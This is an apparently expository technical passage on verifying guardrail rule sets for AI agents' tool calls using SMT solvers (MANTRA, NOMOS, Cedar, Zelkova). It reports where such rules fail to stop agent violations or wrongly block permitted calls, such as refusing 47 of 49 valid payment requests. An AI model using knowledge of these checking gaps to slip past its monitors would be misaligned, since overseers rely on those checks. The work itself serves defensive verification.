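A rule set can be consistent and still not fit the tools. *MANTRA* (May 2026) describes a way to find such mismatches. A language model reads part of a manual and separately writes two descriptions of it. One is a set of checks for a particular task, which specify the calls the agent must make, must not make, or must make in a certain order. The other is a model of the tools that lists each tool's preconditions and effects on a set of state variables.

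The solver Z3 compares the two descriptions on all traces of up to 16 calls. The formula has variables for the tool, its arguments and the state at each position, and any state variable that a tool doesn't change keeps its value. Z3 answers two questions:

- Can a trace pass every check but break a tool's precondition? If so, the checks may be too weak or the tool model too strict.
- Can a trace that the tool model allows fail exactly one check? If so, that check may be too strict.

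In a task about buying hardware, the rules required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse picker, but didn't specify the order. Z3 returned a trace in which the agent assigned the picker first, which broke a precondition, so the repair required the inventory check to come first. A language model proposes these repairs for up to five rounds, and a person can review any problems that remain.

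The checks contain fixed values, while the tool model can use arithmetic, so comparing them can also catch calculation errors. If a check required a payment of 20,040 cents on INV-7, but the tool model's formula `amount = total − discount` gave a different amount, Z3 would find the conflict.

Across six domains, 297 of 703 generated tasks passed automatic validation. The researchers inspected these and removed 12, partly because some checks required an exact string as an argument. The share of tasks that remained ranged from 26% for a 16,644-word cabin safety manual with 148 tools to 71% for the airline policy.

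The researchers found no case where the language model made the same mistake in both descriptions. But rules from different sources can also share a mistake. In NOMOS, a rule against modifying basic-economy bookings also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The handwritten reference rules had the same fault, so they matched all 228 refusals by the compiled airline rules.

A search with a fixed bound on the number of calls can miss conflicts that need more calls. Suppose the rules allow any number of payments of up to 1,000 cents, but the payment tool rejects any payment that would bring the total above 20,000. The shortest conflicting trace has 21 payments, so a search of up to 16 calls finds nothing. Raising the bound helps, but MANTRA reports that this increased solving time significantly, especially when no conflict existed.

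The search can also start from any possible state, not only from the beginning of a session. If it starts from a state where the agent has already paid 19,500 cents, a single payment of 1,000 cents reveals the conflict. However, this search may also report conflicts in states that no session can reach.

Even with the bound, some queries are undecidable. The tool model may multiply unknown integers, and a solver can fail to answer a query that includes such multiplication, even if the query covers only one call.

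### Rules that can never fire

A rule is useless if no call can meet its condition. For example, an author might want to flag discounts above 15% and add two limits that each look sensible:

```
100·d > 15·t  ∧  t ≥ 24000  ∧  d ≤ 3600
```

If the total is at least 24,000, a discount above 15% must exceed 3,600, so a solver returns "unsat". A rule about withdrawn confirmations is equally useless if no tool records withdrawals.

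Cedar's validator catches the simplest cases. It checks a policy against the declared types and warns if the policy is false for every kind of request (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). It doesn't solve inequalities, so it would not detect the problem with the 15% rule. Validation is also optional, and Cedar can run policies that fail it.

Cedar has an analyser that translates policies into solver queries. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five of its analyses. Two test whether a set of policies allows everything or denies everything. The other three compare two sets, testing whether they are equivalent, whether they have no permitted request in common, and whether one allows everything the other does. A permitting policy never affects the outcome if another already allows everything it allows. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds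 to solve, and the tool found two redundant or overshadowed policies in each of three applications.

Replaying recorded sessions can reveal rules that fire too often. In a telecoms policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in sessions where the agent had succeeded. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a phone line, so it had to be removed only from the payment tool.

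If a rule never fires during a replay, the agent may simply have behaved well. A solver query can show whether any call could trigger the rule.

None of these tests detects a missing rule. With NOMOS running, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiled set had no rule.

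### How Cedar and Zelkova limit what a policy can express

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that a solver can, in principle, always answer questions about its policies:

| Feature | What Cedar allows | Why analysis stays decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | 64-bit values, with an error on overflow | Each variable has finitely many values |
| Strings | Equality, and `like` with a fixed pattern that may contain `*` | Every pattern is a regular expression |
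| Control flow | No general loops | Each policy becomes a formula of limited size |
| Groups | Nested membership, such as a user in a team | The formula covers only the members and groups that the policy can reach |

Group membership must never be circular. Expressing this condition for every possible group would require quantifiers, which would make the analysis undecidable. A policy can refer to only finitely many groups, so the analyser imposes the condition only on those.

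Cedar originally allowed multiplication only by a constant. A later design proposal removed this restriction because general multiplication is only slightly harder for the solver when integers have a fixed number of bits.

Fixed-size integers also let the analyser find overflow errors. For the earlier policy that multiplies a refund by 100, it can find that a refund of 92,233,720,368,547,759 dollars overflows and gets past the limit. A query over unlimited integers would find no such refund.

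Cedar can express the invoice equation if all three amounts are integers and a program supplies the total and discount with each request. The directory rule is harder to express because `like` needs a fixed pattern, but the user confirms the directory during the session. The program could instead represent directories as nested groups, and the policy could test membership. The analysis still covers only one request at a time, so it can't detect two rules that block each other because of the order of calls.

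Torlak proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the five analyses miss no violations and raise no false alarms, provided the underlying solver is correct. AWS gives the example of checking whether a policy could ever let anyone but the owner view a resource.

Zelkova, Amazon's analyser for AWS access policies, handles a simpler language and runs about a billion times a day. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes this language as having integer comparison but no arithmetic or string length. It therefore can't express the invoice rule, but a pattern such as `/srv/reports/*` can express the directory rule for one fixed directory if the paths are normalised.

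In these patterns, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into prefix, suffix and substring tests. For `ab*bc`, it checks that a string begins with "ab" and ends with "bc". The string "abc" passes both tests but doesn't match the pattern, so Zelkova excludes it separately. Patterns with a `?` or more than two `*` become regular expressions.

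The resulting problem is PSPACE-complete, yet Zelkova solved 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds. General solvers still failed on some small queries. For example, neither Z3 nor CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because anything that matches the first pattern also matches the second.

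Amazon therefore added a solver based on finite automata, and Zelkova runs it in parallel with the other two and uses the first answer. The new solver was fastest on only 525 of a million satisfiable queries, but on many of those the other two never finished. If all three run out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown" (Backes et al.). Before deployment, the rule's author can then simplify the pattern and try again, but an agent in the middle of a session would have to wait or abandon the call.
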